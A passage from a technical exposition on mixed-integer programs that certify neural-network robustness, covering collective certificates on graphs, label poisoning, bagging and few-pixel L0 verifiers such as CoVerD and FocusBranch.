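The indicator variable t_n can be 1 only if the attacker places at least p_n additions in the receptive field of prediction n. This is a big-M constraint with p_n as its constant. The implication is needed in only one direction, as in the program for maximising errors. The optimal value is a number of predictions that provably stay unchanged, whether or not they were correct.

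Schuchardt and colleagues derive this program from the true problem in two steps. The true problem is to minimise the number of unchanged predictions over all graphs the attacker can produce, which is usually intractable. They first replace "unchanged" with "certified as unchanged". This can only lower the count, so the result remains a valid guarantee. But it does not yet improve on separate counting, because the base certificate depends only on the total number of additions. An attacker who uses the whole budget still defeats the certificate of every prediction with p_n ≤ r.

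The gain comes from the second step, which uses locality to ignore additions outside the receptive field of prediction n. Restoring the original attributes outside this field in any altered graph leaves the prediction unchanged, because it does not depend on them. The restored graph contains only b·ψ(n) additions. If that number is below p_n, the base certificate proves that the prediction equals the prediction for the original graph.

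### Three nodes and one budget

Suppose three predictions have receptive fields that share no nodes, their thresholds are p = (2, 2, 3), and the attacker can make r = 3 additions. Separate certificates guarantee 0 of the 3 predictions, because three additions are enough to reach any one threshold. Reaching two thresholds takes at least 2 + 2 = 4 additions, so the joint program guarantees 2 of 3.

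| Budget r | Guaranteed separately | Guaranteed jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 or more | 0 | 0 |

Overlapping receptive fields reduce the advantage of the joint program. If one node lies in the receptive fields of predictions 1 and 2, two additions at that node count against both, and the joint guarantee for r = 3 falls to 1. If one node lies in all three receptive fields, three additions there exceed the limit of every certificate, and the joint guarantee falls to 0, the same as with separate counting.

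### Results on citation graphs

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on Citeseer, a citation graph with 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges. They used a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines each node's attributes with those of its neighbours, so each prediction depends on nodes at most two edges away. The base certificate came from randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most frequent prediction. For deleted attributes, the average certifiable radius rose from 7.18 with separate certificates to 351.73 with the joint program.

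This average reflects the size of the budgets at which predictions are certified, but not how many predictions are certified. It weights each budget r by the share of nodes certified at that budget, so halving every share would leave it unchanged. For example, a method that certifies all nodes up to a budget of 700 and none beyond it has an average of 350, and so does a method that certifies a tenth of the nodes up to the same budget.

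The share of nodes certified at a fixed budget is easier to interpret. On Cora-ML, another citation graph, separate certificates covered half of the nodes for at most 6 deleted attributes, while the joint certificate covered half for up to 39.

All these results come from the linear relaxation, which lets the attacker change a fraction of an attribute and defeat a fraction of a certificate. The guarantee is still valid. Computing a certificate for Citeseer took 0.29 seconds on average. On Cora, the exact program took up to 94 hours, and the share it certified differed from the relaxed result by at most 4.3%. The comparison only covered budgets of up to about a dozen changes, so it is unknown how much the relaxation loses at budgets in the hundreds.

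If the attacker can make several kinds of change, a single threshold no longer describes a base certificate. For example, a certificate might fail after five deleted attributes, or after two deleted attributes and one deleted edge. The program then has a binary variable for each such minimal combination, and t_n can be 1 only if the attack makes at least as many changes of each kind as one of these combinations. The constraint c_i ≤ Σ_j s_ij handles the choice among wrong classes in a similar way.

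As printed, the budget constraints in this larger program apply the limit on attribute deletions to the variable for additions and leave deletions unlimited, so they are worth checking before copying the program.

The program can also include restrictions that the base certificate does not model, such as a limit on changes per node or on the number of nodes the attacker controls. On Cora-ML, with a total budget of 1,000 deleted edges, allowing only one deletion per node more than doubled the certified share.

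The joint program has no advantage when every prediction depends on the whole graph. Every entry of ψ(n) is then 1, so b·ψ(n) is the total number of changes and the optimum equals the separate count. Edge additions cause this even in a two-layer network, because the attacker can connect any two nodes and ψ(n) has to include every node that can influence prediction n in some allowed graph.

### Weights in place of receptive fields

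Many networks use the whole input for each prediction but rely mostly on a nearby part of it. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) extends the program to such networks by changing the random noise.

Ordinary smoothing adds noise of the same strength everywhere, so the base certificate for each prediction covers a ball around the input. Any perturbation of length ε defeats every certificate with a radius of at most ε at once, and the joint count therefore equals the separate count. Localized smoothing uses a different noise pattern for each prediction or group of neighbouring predictions, with weak noise on the parts of the input that matter most for those predictions and strong noise elsewhere.

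For perturbations measured by L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes, the base certificate of prediction n holds as long as

Σ_d w_d(n) · (x′_d − x_d)² < η(n).

With Gaussian noise, the weight w_d(n) is 1 divided by the variance of the noise on feature d. The threshold η(n) grows with the probability that the network predicts the winning label under noise. If b_d is the squared change in feature d, the new program minimises Σ t_n subject to b·w(n) ≥ (1 − t_n) η(n) for every n and Σ_d b_d ≤ ε².

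| | Receptive fields | Localized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on prediction n | ψ(n), entries 0 or 1 | w(n), any nonnegative entries |
| Threshold | p_n | η(n) |
| Attack variables b | Whole numbers of changes | Squared changes, not restricted to whole numbers |
| Budget | r | ε² |
| Meaning of t_n = 1 | The certificate may fail | The certificate holds |

t_n has opposite meanings in the two programs, so combining the objective of one with the constraints of the other gives an optimum of 0 for any network.

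An example with two predictions and two features shows why unequal weights help. The noise has standard deviation 0.5 on a prediction's own feature and 1 on the other, so the weights are (4, 1) and (1, 4). Both thresholds are 1. Changing the first feature by 0.5 gives 4 × 0.25 = 1, which defeats the first certificate, and the same change in the second feature defeats the second. Defeating both requires a distance of at least √0.4, or about 0.63, reached at the squared changes b = (0.2, 0.2). For ε = 0.6, separate certificates therefore guarantee 0 of 2 predictions, and the joint program guarantees 1.

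The image experiments used U-Net, a network that labels each pixel, on photographs from the Pascal-VOC collection. In one configuration, separate certificates based on localized noise covered no predictions beyond ε = 0.45, while the joint program certified some up to 1.15.

The method divided each image into 15 regions, each with its own noise pattern, so it had to classify 15 times as many noisy images as ordinary smoothing for the same number of samples per pixel. When ordinary smoothing used that many too, it gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness over most of the range.

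On Citeseer, localized smoothing outperformed ordinary smoothing even with the same total number of samples, especially against deleted attributes. In some cases it was also over 7 percentage points more accurate. Predictions on a citation graph depend strongly on nearby nodes, so strong noise on distant nodes has little effect on them.

### Flipped training labels

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data instead of the input. The victim usually trains a network once and then uses it for many predictions, so the attacker must choose one altered training set for all of them. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) count how many test predictions can change when the attacker flips at most a fraction ε of the m training labels.

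The program must determine the trained network for every possible set of labels. Training is itself an optimisation problem, so one optimisation is nested inside another. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the inner problem with the conditions its solution must satisfy.

They can do this for infinitely wide networks with a certain loss function, because such a network makes the same predictions after training as a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM is a classifier whose training problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. This SVM uses the network's neural tangent kernel, a fixed table of numbers Q_ij that describe how training on node j affects the output for node i. Each labelled node i has a label y_i of 1 or −1, and training sets a weight α_i between 0 and a constant C for it. The output for test node t is p_t = Σ_i y_i α_i Q_ti, and its sign gives the predicted class.

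The weights α are optimal exactly when there are numbers u_i ≥ 0 and v_i ≥ 0 that satisfy, for every labelled node i:

- Σ_j y_i y_j α_j Q_ij − 1 − u_i + v_i = 0
- u_i α_i = 0
- v_i (C − α_i) = 0

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of the training problem, and they determine the trained model without any training steps. For a single training node with Q₁₁ = 2 and C = 1, the first condition becomes 2α − 1 − u + v = 0. Since u and v cannot be negative, α cannot be 0, which would give v = 0 and u = −1, or 1, which would give u = 0 and v = −1. So α lies strictly between 0 and 1, both u and v are 0, and α = 0.5.

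In the full program, the labels are also variables, and a constraint limits the number of flipped labels to εm, rounded down. The conditions now contain products of labels and weights, which linear constraints can represent exactly because each label is 1 or −1 and each weight is bounded. For each of the conditions u_i α_i = 0 and v_i (C − α_i) = 0, a binary variable determines which factor must be zero.

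The indicator c_t equals 1 if the prediction for test node t changes. If the output was positive after training on the original labels, the constraints are

- p_t ≤ h_t(1 − c_t)
- p_t ≥ l_t c_t

where h_t = C Σ_i |Q_ti| and l_t = −h_t are bounds on the output. With c_t = 1 the output must be zero or negative, and with c_t = 0 it must be zero or positive. For a negative original output, the signs are reversed. The program maximises Σ c_t, so it counts an output of exactly zero as a change. It has 3m binary variables for training and one for each test node.

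The result is exact for an infinitely wide network and for an SVM with any kernel. The outputs of a network of finite width w differ from those of the SVM by order ln w / √w with high probability. If a flipped label brings p_t close to zero without changing its sign, a finite network's prediction could still change.

The main experiments used several types of graph network, each with one hidden layer. One dataset consists of the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with 10 labelled nodes per class. The table gives the share of predictions that provably stay unchanged, averaged over five runs with 50 test nodes each. A simplified graph convolutional network (SGC) omits the nonlinear function of the GCN, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) ignores the edges.

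| Network | 1 flip (ε = 0.05) | 2 flips (ε = 0.10) | 3 flips (ε = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| SGC | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| MLP | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

At ε = 0.2, which allows four flips, separate certificates don't guarantee that any of the graph networks' predictions will stay the same. The collective certificate guarantees that more than 40% will stay the same for every graph network in the comparison. Each prediction can therefore change under some set of four flips, but no single set can change 60% or more of them.

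The certified share then hardly falls. For SGC, it drops by 0.8 percentage points (two of the 250 predictions) between ε = 0.2 and 0.25, compared with 25.6 points between 0.05 and 0.10. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other datasets and have no explanation for them yet.

Trying every set of up to four flips seems feasible for the two-class Cora-ML data, although they consider such a search infeasible beyond one or two flips. With 20 labels, there are 6,196 label sets to try, and each requires training an SVM on only 20 nodes. The search could independently check the mixed-integer program's results. The number of label sets grows quickly with more labels, but so does the difficulty of the MILP, and the method is currently limited to graphs about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer.

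### Majority votes from poisoned classifiers

A mixed-integer program can provide a certificate for tens of thousands of training examples if it uses a worst-case assumption about training. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) study bagging, which trains G classifiers on different subsets of the training data and predicts the class with the most votes. They assume that the attacker fully controls any classifier whose training subset contains an altered example.

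Let P_i = 1 if the attacker modifies training example i, A_g = 1 if the attacker controls classifier g, and Y_j = 1 if the prediction for test input j changes. The variable Z_jl equals 1 if class l overtakes the original prediction for input j. The program maximises Σ_j Y_j subject to:

- Σ_i P_i ≤ r
- A_g ≤ the sum of P_i over the examples in the training subset of g, for every classifier g
- D_jl Z_jl ≤ Σ_g k_gjl A_g for every test input j and every other class l
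- Y_j ≤ Σ_l Z_jl for every test input j

Here D_jl is the original class's vote lead over class l, and k_gjl is the amount by which controlling classifier g can reduce that lead. It is 2 if g voted for the original class, because that class loses a vote and class l gains one. It is 0 if g already voted for l, and 1 if g voted for any other class. This form is equivalent to the integer program in the paper's appendix, which writes the third and fourth constraints as either-or conditions. Both formulations count a tie as a change. If a tie preserves the original prediction, adding 1 to D_jl makes the count exact.

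Suppose five classifiers, trained on separate subsets of the data, vote on three inputs with two possible classes. An attacker can modify one training example and so control one classifier. Classifiers 1, 2 and 3 support the original prediction for input A, classifiers 3, 4 and 5 support it for input B, and classifiers 1, 2 and 4 support it for input C. Each prediction wins by 3 votes to 2, so the attacker can change it by controlling any one of its supporters. Certifying each input separately therefore guarantees none of the three predictions. But no classifier supports all three, so the attacker can change at most two, and the collective certificate guarantees that at least one stays the same.

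Random subsets weaken this defence, because one training example may appear in many of them. If the attacker can affect more than half of the G classifiers, the certificate is 0. When no example appears in more than Γ subsets, the attacker must modify more than G/(2Γ) examples to do this. (The paper prints N, the size of the training set, in place of G.) Chen and colleagues therefore propose hash bagging, which assigns each example to a subset using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number.

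If the subsets do not overlap, an inserted or deleted example affects one classifier. A modified example affects up to two, because it may move from one subset to another. The program can then choose the variables A_g directly, so the number of possible attacks depends on the number of classifiers (for example, 50) rather than the number of training examples (60,000).

The table shows how many of 10,000 test predictions provably stay unchanged with hash bagging. The budget is the number of classifiers the attacker can affect in each group of non-overlapping subsets, as a share of G. "Split" means the program runs on small groups of test inputs and adds up the results.

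| Data | Classifiers G | Budget | Separate | Joint | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (customer records) | 20 | 5% | 9,599 | 9,718 | not used |
| Electricity (prices) | 20 | 5% | 9,858 | 9,915 | not used |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 50 | 5% | 9,576 | 9,726 | 9,666 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 25% | 8,238 | 8,329 | 8,491 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5% | 8,221 | 8,393 | 8,694 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25% | 4,229 | 4,290 | 4,826 |

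On the Bank data, the joint program lowers the largest possible number of changed predictions from 401 to 282, or by 29.7%. The improvement is much smaller than on citation graphs, probably because every classifier votes on every test input, so an attack on one classifier weakens many predictions at once. The joint program's advantage usually shrinks as the attacker's budget grows, because a stronger attacker can change most of the vulnerable predictions together.

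As with batches under a universal perturbation, splitting cannot give a better guarantee than the joint program if the solver finishes the joint program. Splitting gives the better guarantee in three of the four image rows because the solver had a limit of two seconds per test input and returned loose bounds for the larger joint program.

### Randomized attacks on several classifiers

In bagging, the classifiers vote. A defender can instead keep several classifiers and choose one in secret. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) examines an attacker who knows all the classifiers but not which one the defender will use. An attack δ assigns a separate perturbation to each data point, and every classifier receives the same altered points.

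For one classifier c, let M_c(δ) be the number of data points that it misclassifies under attack δ. The attacker may do better by choosing at random among several attacks. Suppose there are one data point and two classifiers, and attack δ₁ makes only the first classifier wrong while δ₂ makes only the second wrong. A defender who knows the attack can always pick a classifier that is correct. If the attacker tosses a fair coin to choose between them, each classifier is wrong with probability 1/2.

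With probabilities q_1, q_2, … for the attacks δ₁, δ₂, …, the expected number of errors of classifier c is Σ_i q_i M_c(δ_i). This weighted average of counts need not be a whole number. The *misclassification value* is the smallest such average over all classifiers, divided by the number of data points. To test whether the attacker can reach a value of α, the program requires

Σ_j Σ_i q_i ℓ_ij^c ≥ α|X| for every classifier c,

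where ℓ_ij^c is 1 if classifier c misclassifies data point j under attack i, and |X| is the number of data points. The probabilities are variables, so each term multiplies a continuous variable by a binary one, and Gross and colleagues replace the products with big-M constraints. If no solution exists, no mixture of the given number of attacks reaches α.

To search for the strongest attack, they keep these constraints and maximise the expected errors summed over classifiers, data points and attacks. This sum differs from the misclassification value, which depends on the classifier with the fewest expected errors. In the example with two classifiers, the sum is 1 for every choice of probabilities, but the misclassification value is 0.2 when q₁ = 0.2 and 0.5 when q₁ = 0.5. Maximising the misclassification value itself requires one extra variable v as the objective, with v ≤ Σ_j Σ_i q_i ℓ_ij^c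 for every classifier c.

The program must also fix the number of attacks in advance. Gross and colleagues prove that (|X| + 1)^|C| attacks are always enough for |X| images and |C| classifiers, because two attacks that cause the same number of errors on every classifier can be merged. For four images and three classifiers, this bound is 125. A standard result on zero-sum games shows that an optimal mixture needs at most |C| attacks, which is three in this example.

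A robustness claim can be incomplete if the program allows too few attacks. In one test, three classifiers counted as robust at α = 0.9, but the program allowed only two attacks. Suppose each of three attacks fools two classifiers on all four images and the remaining classifier on three of them, and that the remaining classifier is different for each attack. An equal mixture of the three attacks has a value of 11/12, or about 0.92, but no mixture of two attacks exceeds 0.875.

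The tests in the main tables involved two or three classifiers and two to four images of at most 10 × 10 pixels. The MILP solver finished most of them within a minute. In many cases, the strongest attack had a misclassification value of 1, while the best deterministic attack in the comparison reached at most 0.75. A value of 1 means that every attack in the mixture fools every classifier on every image. Any one of them would do equally well alone, so the gap does not demonstrate an advantage of randomization. The deterministic attacks scored lower because each was optimized against a single classifier.

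## Counting changed input features

The counts so far measure the damage an attack does. A program can also measure the size of an attack by counting how many input features the adversary must change before the network misclassifies a given input. This number is an L0 distance, the number of features in which two inputs differ.

### One binary variable per feature

Let x* be an input that the network classifies correctly. Feature v has the clean value x*_v and may take any value from l_v to u_v. The binary variable z_v controls whether it may change:

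x*_v + (l_v − x*_v) z_v ≤ x_v ≤ x*_v + (u_v − x*_v) z_v

If z_v = 0, both bounds equal x*_v, so the feature keeps its clean value. If z_v = 1, the constraint becomes l_v ≤ x_v ≤ u_v. For a pixel with clean value 0.3 and a range from 0 to 1, the full constraint is 0.3 − 0.3z ≤ x ≤ 0.3 + 0.7z.

The program minimises Σ z_v subject to these constraints, along with the description of the network and the condition that at least one margin is zero or negative. The variables s_j, which select a wrong class, express that condition as they do in a program that counts errors. The minimum is denoted r*.

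Under the constraint, z_v = 1 allows feature v to change but does not force it to. If the feature keeps its clean value, changing z_v from 1 to 0 is feasible and lowers the objective by 1. Minimisation therefore makes Σ z_v equal the number of changed features at the optimum.

A colour pixel has three values, which should share one z_v if the program is meant to count pixels. A 32 × 32 colour image then needs 1,024 binary variables. With a separate variable for each value, the program would need 3,072, and its minimum could be up to three times as high for the same network and image. Anyone reporting a number of changed "features" in a colour image should therefore say whether they mean pixels or individual values.

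If every feature is 0 or 1, the L1 distance equals the number of changed features. The change in feature v is x_v when x*_v = 0 and 1 − x_v when x*_v = 1, so the distance is linear in x. When the inputs are binary, the L1 budgets of Kim and Luedtke therefore limit the number of changed features. If features move in steps of 1/q instead, an L1 budget of ε allows changes to as many as qε of them.

### What the minimum proves

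If the minimum is r*, changing any set of fewer than r* features to any allowed values leaves the label the same. Some set of r* features is enough for an attack, but most sets of that size may be harmless.

Suppose a linear classifier has two classes and four features, and its margin at x* is 1.0. Moving each feature to its worst allowed value reduces the margin by 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. An attack then has to satisfy

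0.6z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.3z₃ + 0.1z₄ ≥ 1.0.

Even the most harmful change to a single feature leaves a margin of 0.4, so changing one feature provably cannot change the label. Changing features 1 and 2 together can reduce the margin by 1.1, so r* = 2. Changing any of the other five pairs reduces it by at most 0.9 and cannot change the label.

The linear relaxation sets z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.8, which gives a lower bound of 1.8 on r*. Since r* is a whole number, it must be at least 2. For a linear classifier with two classes, rounding the relaxed minimum up always gives r*. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, and relaxing the neurons can lower the bound much further.

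When the program limits Σ z_v to a budget of k, allowing fractional z_v gives the tightest convex relaxation of the constraints on the input features. For a given x, the smallest z_v allowed is the scaled change in feature v, which is the change divided by the distance from x*_v to the end of its range in that direction. Raising the pixel above from 0.3 to 0.65 uses half of the available 0.7, so it needs z = 0.5. The relaxation therefore contains every input within the ranges whose scaled changes add up to at most k. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, prove that this set is the convex hull of the L0 ball, the smallest convex set that contains every input with at most k changes. Their result for colour images uses the largest scaled change in each pixel, as does a program with one shared z_v per pixel.

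Replacing the two constants with a single M = 1 would make the constraints looser. At z = 0.5, the pixel could then take any value from 0 to 0.8 instead of 0.15 to 0.65.

Minimising Σ z_v without an upper limit leaves very few neurons stable, because the bounds l and u on every neuron must hold for all images within the ranges, including ones that have nothing in common with x*. With a budget of k changes, the bounds only have to cover images that differ from x* in at most k pixels. Solving the program then shows whether r* is greater than k, and repeating this for different budgets finds r*.

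### Why the maximum proves little

The constraints above do not correctly count changed features when the objective is to maximise that number while keeping every margin positive. They allow every z_v to equal 1 even when x equals x*, so for any correctly classified input the maximum is the total number of features, even if none has changed.

To force a change of at least η, the program needs two binary variables per feature, p_v for an increase and n_v for a decrease, with p_v + n_v ≤ 1 and

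x*_v + η p_v + (l_v − x*_v) n_v ≤ x_v ≤ x*_v + (u_v − x*_v) p_v − η n_v.

The sum of all p_v and n_v now counts real changes, but its maximum still describes only one input that keeps its label. Making all 784 pixels slightly lighter or darker will often leave the label unchanged. The maximum is then 784, even if the adversary could change the label by altering one pixel by a larger amount. As with the minimum number of errors, the optimisation selects the case most favourable to the network.

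### Features that can vary freely

A guarantee about many features must cover every combination of their allowed values. Call a set S of features *free* if the label stays the same for every such combination while all other features keep their clean values. Finding the largest free set means maximising the size of S subject to a condition on every x that differs from x* only in S. An ordinary MILP cannot encode this condition directly, because its variables describe one x at a time.

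In the linear example, a set is free if its reductions add up to less than 1.0. Features 2, 3 and 4 add up to 0.9, so they form a free set. Features 1, 3 and 4 add up to exactly 1.0, which makes a tie and therefore an error. The same classifier gives three different numbers:

| Quantity | Value | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest changed features that alter the label | 2 | Any change to one feature is harmless |
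| Size of the largest free set | 3 | Any change to features 2, 3 and 4 is harmless |
| Most features changed in an input that keeps its label | 4 | None beyond that one input |

Every set with fewer than r* features is free, and larger sets may be free as well, but only for particular choices of features.

For a linear classifier, the worst x for a given S is known in advance, so the condition becomes a single linear constraint that the reductions from the chosen features add up to less than the margin. Linear lower bounds on the margins that hold for all allowed inputs extend this to networks. Let b_j be the bound's value at x* for wrong class j, and let d_jv be the most that feature v can lower it. The program maximises Σ z_v subject to b_j − Σ_v d_jv z_v ≥ κ for every j, where κ is a small positive constant. Every set it returns is free, although a larger free set may exist.

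An exact search can alternate between a MILP that proposes sets and a complete verifier that checks them:

1. Choose the largest S that satisfies the constraints collected so far. At first there are none, so S contains every feature.
2. Check whether S is free, and stop if it is.
3. Otherwise, take the misclassified input that the verifier found and let D be the features in which it differs from x*. No free set contains all of D, so add the constraint Σ_{v∈D} z_v ≤ |D| − 1 and return to step 1.

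Each constraint excludes only sets that are not free, so the first free set the search finds is as large as any other. In the example, the first check might find an attack on features 1 and 2, which adds the constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. If the search then proposes features 1, 3 and 4, the verifier finds the tie and the search adds z₁ + z₃ + z₄ ≤ 2. The third proposal, features 2, 3 and 4, passes the check. For an image, the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

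A method that needs less computation checks each feature once and adds it to S if the enlarged set is still free. In the example, checking the features in order adds 1 and 3 and rejects 2 and 4. The result cannot be extended, but it has only two features instead of three.

Research on formal explanations describes such sets by their complement. Fixing the features outside S at their clean values guarantees the label, and researchers call these features an abductive explanation if none of them can be moved into S without losing this guarantee. The largest free set leaves the smallest explanation, which in the example is feature 1 alone.

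### From free sets to few-pixel certificates

In early MILP work on adversarial images, Fischetti and Jo minimised the L1 distance rather than the number of changed pixels. They found that changing two or three well-placed pixels was often enough to make a digit classifier with 24 hidden neurons give a specified wrong answer. They mentioned a limit on the number of changed pixels as a possible extra constraint but reported no test of it.

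Their pixel counts are upper bounds on r*, because the nearest attack in L1 distance may change more pixels than necessary. Suppose the margin is 1.0. One pixel lowers it by 1 per unit of change and can change by up to 1, while two others lower it by 2 per unit but can change by only up to 0.3 each. The nearest attack has an L1 distance of 0.5 and changes both of the stronger pixels, although changing the first pixel alone would be enough.

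Dedicated L0 verifiers fix a number of pixels k and try to prove that r* is greater than k. Checking every set of k pixels is impractical unless k is very small, since a 784-pixel image has about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels and 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five. But proving that a larger set is free also proves that all its subsets are free, so a single free set of 50 pixels covers 230,300 sets of four.

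Calzone, a verifier from 2023, uses a *covering*, which is a collection of pixel sets, called blocks, chosen so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block. For seven pixels and k = 2, the seven blocks {1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7} and {1,3,7} cover all 21 pairs. If no change to the pixels within any one block alters the label, then no change to two pixels does either.

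*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Calzone checks the blocks. Calzone first runs GPUPoly, a bound-propagation tool for graphics processors, letting every pixel in the block take any value. If the proof fails, Calzone splits the block into smaller ones that cover all its subsets of k pixels. If the failed block has exactly k pixels, Calzone sends it to a MILP solver instead, which makes the method complete. Larger blocks require fewer checks but fail more often, so Calzone tests 400 random sets of each size up to 99 and uses the results to choose block sizes.

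The number of blocks limits this approach. Calzone often failed to finish within five hours for k = 5. Its successor, CoVerD, introduced by Shapira and colleagues, starts from an efficient covering of a larger set of points and deletes the points that do not correspond to pixels. The remaining blocks differ in size but together still cover every set of k pixels. On images that both tools proved robust, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for k = 4 and 5.1 times as fast for k = 5.

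Both tools require more than the certificate needs, because they free all the pixels in a block of 50 although the adversary can change at most k of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen avoid this by computing bounds over the L0 ball. The minimum of a linear function over that ball is its value at x* minus the sum of the k largest single-feature reductions. Raising the margin in the linear example to 1.15 shows the effect for k = 2.

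| Inputs that the bound covers | Lowest margin |
|---|---|
| All four features vary freely | 1.15 − 1.5 = −0.35 |
| Scaled changes add up to at most 2, without range limits | 1.15 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.05 |
| At most two features change | 1.15 − 1.1 = 0.05 |

Only the last bound proves robustness. The middle bound lets feature 1 use the whole budget by moving twice as far as its range allows. In high dimensions, the set that the middle bound covers has almost the same volume as the convex hull, so volume is a poor guide to a relaxation's usefulness. CoVerD ran between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks when the exact bound replaced the first one.

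### How FocusBranch searches over pixels

The improved CoVerD still begins with blocks that must contain all k changed pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that can also fix the changed pixels one at a time. FocusBranch describes each subproblem, or node, by a focus set of pixels and a level l. At most k − l changed pixels may lie outside the focus set. A node with an empty focus set and level 0 covers every attack that changes at most k pixels.

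If FocusBranch cannot prove a node safe, it splits the node in one of two ways:

- When the focus set has exactly as many pixels as the level, each new node adds one further pixel to the set and raises the level by 1.
- When the focus set is larger, smaller sets replace it. At level 2, for example, {1,3,7,8} becomes {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8}, because every pair from the original set lies in one of the three.

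The bound for a node also has a closed form. It first takes the largest reductions inside the focus set, with the level setting how many, and then takes the largest reductions among all remaining pixels until it reaches the budget.

Suppose k = 2, a linear bound on the margin equals 0.85 at x*, and five pixels can reduce it by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Over all attacks on two pixels, the bound falls to 0.85 − 0.9 = −0.05, so the proof fails. FocusBranch can then create five nodes at level 1:

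| Focus set | Largest total reduction | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.5 + 0.4 | −0.05 |
| {2} | 0.4 + 0.5 | −0.05 |
| {3} | 0.3 + 0.5 | 0.05 |
| {4} | 0.2 + 0.5 | 0.15 |
| {5} | 0.1 + 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last three nodes are safe, which rules out every attack that changes pixel 3, 4 or 5. Of the ten possible pairs, only {1,2} remains. FocusBranch discards a new node as soon as one of its possible parents is safe.

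The example keeps the same linear bound, but FocusBranch recomputes the bounds on all neurons for each node. A smaller set of attacks usually makes more neurons stable, so the recomputed bound for {1,2} may be positive. If it is not, FocusBranch passes the node to Gurobi as a MILP in which only those two pixels vary. It needed this step for 206 of the 2,799 cases it verified.

FocusBranch also chooses its starting level. It samples nodes of many sizes at every level, estimates how often the bounds succeed and how long they take, and picks the plan with the shortest predicted time. Starting at level k reproduces the improved CoVerD's method.

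### What the L0 verifiers can prove

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks and compared it with the improved CoVerD. The table adds up the results for the 11 networks they tested at every budget, all of which classify images of digits or clothing. Each case had a 30-minute limit.

| Pixels k | Cases without a known attack | Improved CoVerD | FocusBranch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
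| 4 | 849 | 782 | 839 |
| 5 | 740 | 375 | 641 |
| 6 | 646 | 131 | 367 |

At five pixels, the original CoVerD verified only 100 of the 740 cases. The shares of verified cases are not robust accuracies, because Deng and colleagues first removed every image for which they knew of a successful attack. One fully connected network classified all 100 test images correctly, but known attacks that changed at most five pixels succeeded on 43 of them. FocusBranch proved 52 of the remaining 57 robust, so the network's robust accuracy at k = 5 is between 52% and 57%.

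Part of FocusBranch's lead comes from batching, which lets a graphics processor bound many nodes at once. Deng and colleagues repeated the harder tests on one graphics processor with parallel work switched off, and FocusBranch then verified 432 cases to the improved CoVerD's 352. It verified more cases on fully connected networks (292 to 197) but fewer on convolutional networks (140 to 155). In a convolutional network, a neuron in an early layer depends on only a few pixels. One or two changes outside the focus set can cover most of those pixels, so bounds at low levels are loose, and FocusBranch almost always starts at level k, where its search has no advantage over CoVerD's.

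Small differences between the tools also deserve little weight. For one network at five pixels, the improved CoVerD led FocusBranch 18 cases to 15 in the run without parallel work, but FocusBranch led 18 to 12 in a repeat with the same settings. Deng and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing noise, which changed the search plans, and have since made FocusBranch's planning less sensitive to it.

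The comparison excludes auto_LiRPA because it reported some cases as verified despite known successful attacks. The method behind its L0 bounds is sound, but the code assumes that every input value lies between 0 and 1, and some of the networks rescale their inputs to a different range. Anyone who uses such a tool should check that l_v and u_v refer to the values the network receives after any rescaling.

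The largest network tested had 34,688 neurons. FocusBranch verified eight of nine digit images on it, with a limit of three changed pixels and up to an hour per image. It verified four of five images on a CIFAR-10 network with the same pixel limit, which amounts to nine input values there.

Deng and colleagues also gave Gurobi the whole problem as a single MILP, with a pixel-wise L0 constraint and the network encoding of Tjeng and colleagues. Across budgets of three to six pixels, this approach verified 1,245 cases on the fully connected networks, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch and a total of 1,235 for the improved CoVerD. Solving the MILP directly is therefore a serious option for small fully connected networks, but it verified no cases on the convolutional networks.

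## Solving the program and reading a certificate from the solver's output

A correctly encoded program that counts errors can still run for days, usually because its linear relaxation is weak. The relaxation lets each indicator variable take any value between 0 and 1, so an input can count as partly misclassified. These fractions add up over the batch until the solver removes them by branching.

### Fractions of an error

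When there is only one wrong class, the constraint m_i(δ) ≤ M_i(1 − s_i) allows s_i to be as large as 1 − m_i(δ)/M_i, capped at 1. An input whose margin is half of M_i therefore counts as half an error, although the network classifies it correctly. The table shows the largest possible fractions in the four-input example, where the margins are 0.5 + δ, 0.4 − δ, 0.8 − δ and 0.9 + δ.

| Input | Smallest valid M | δ = 0, smallest M | δ = 0.4, smallest M | δ = 0.4, M = 10 |
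|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.910 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.714 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.556 | 0.778 | 0.960 |
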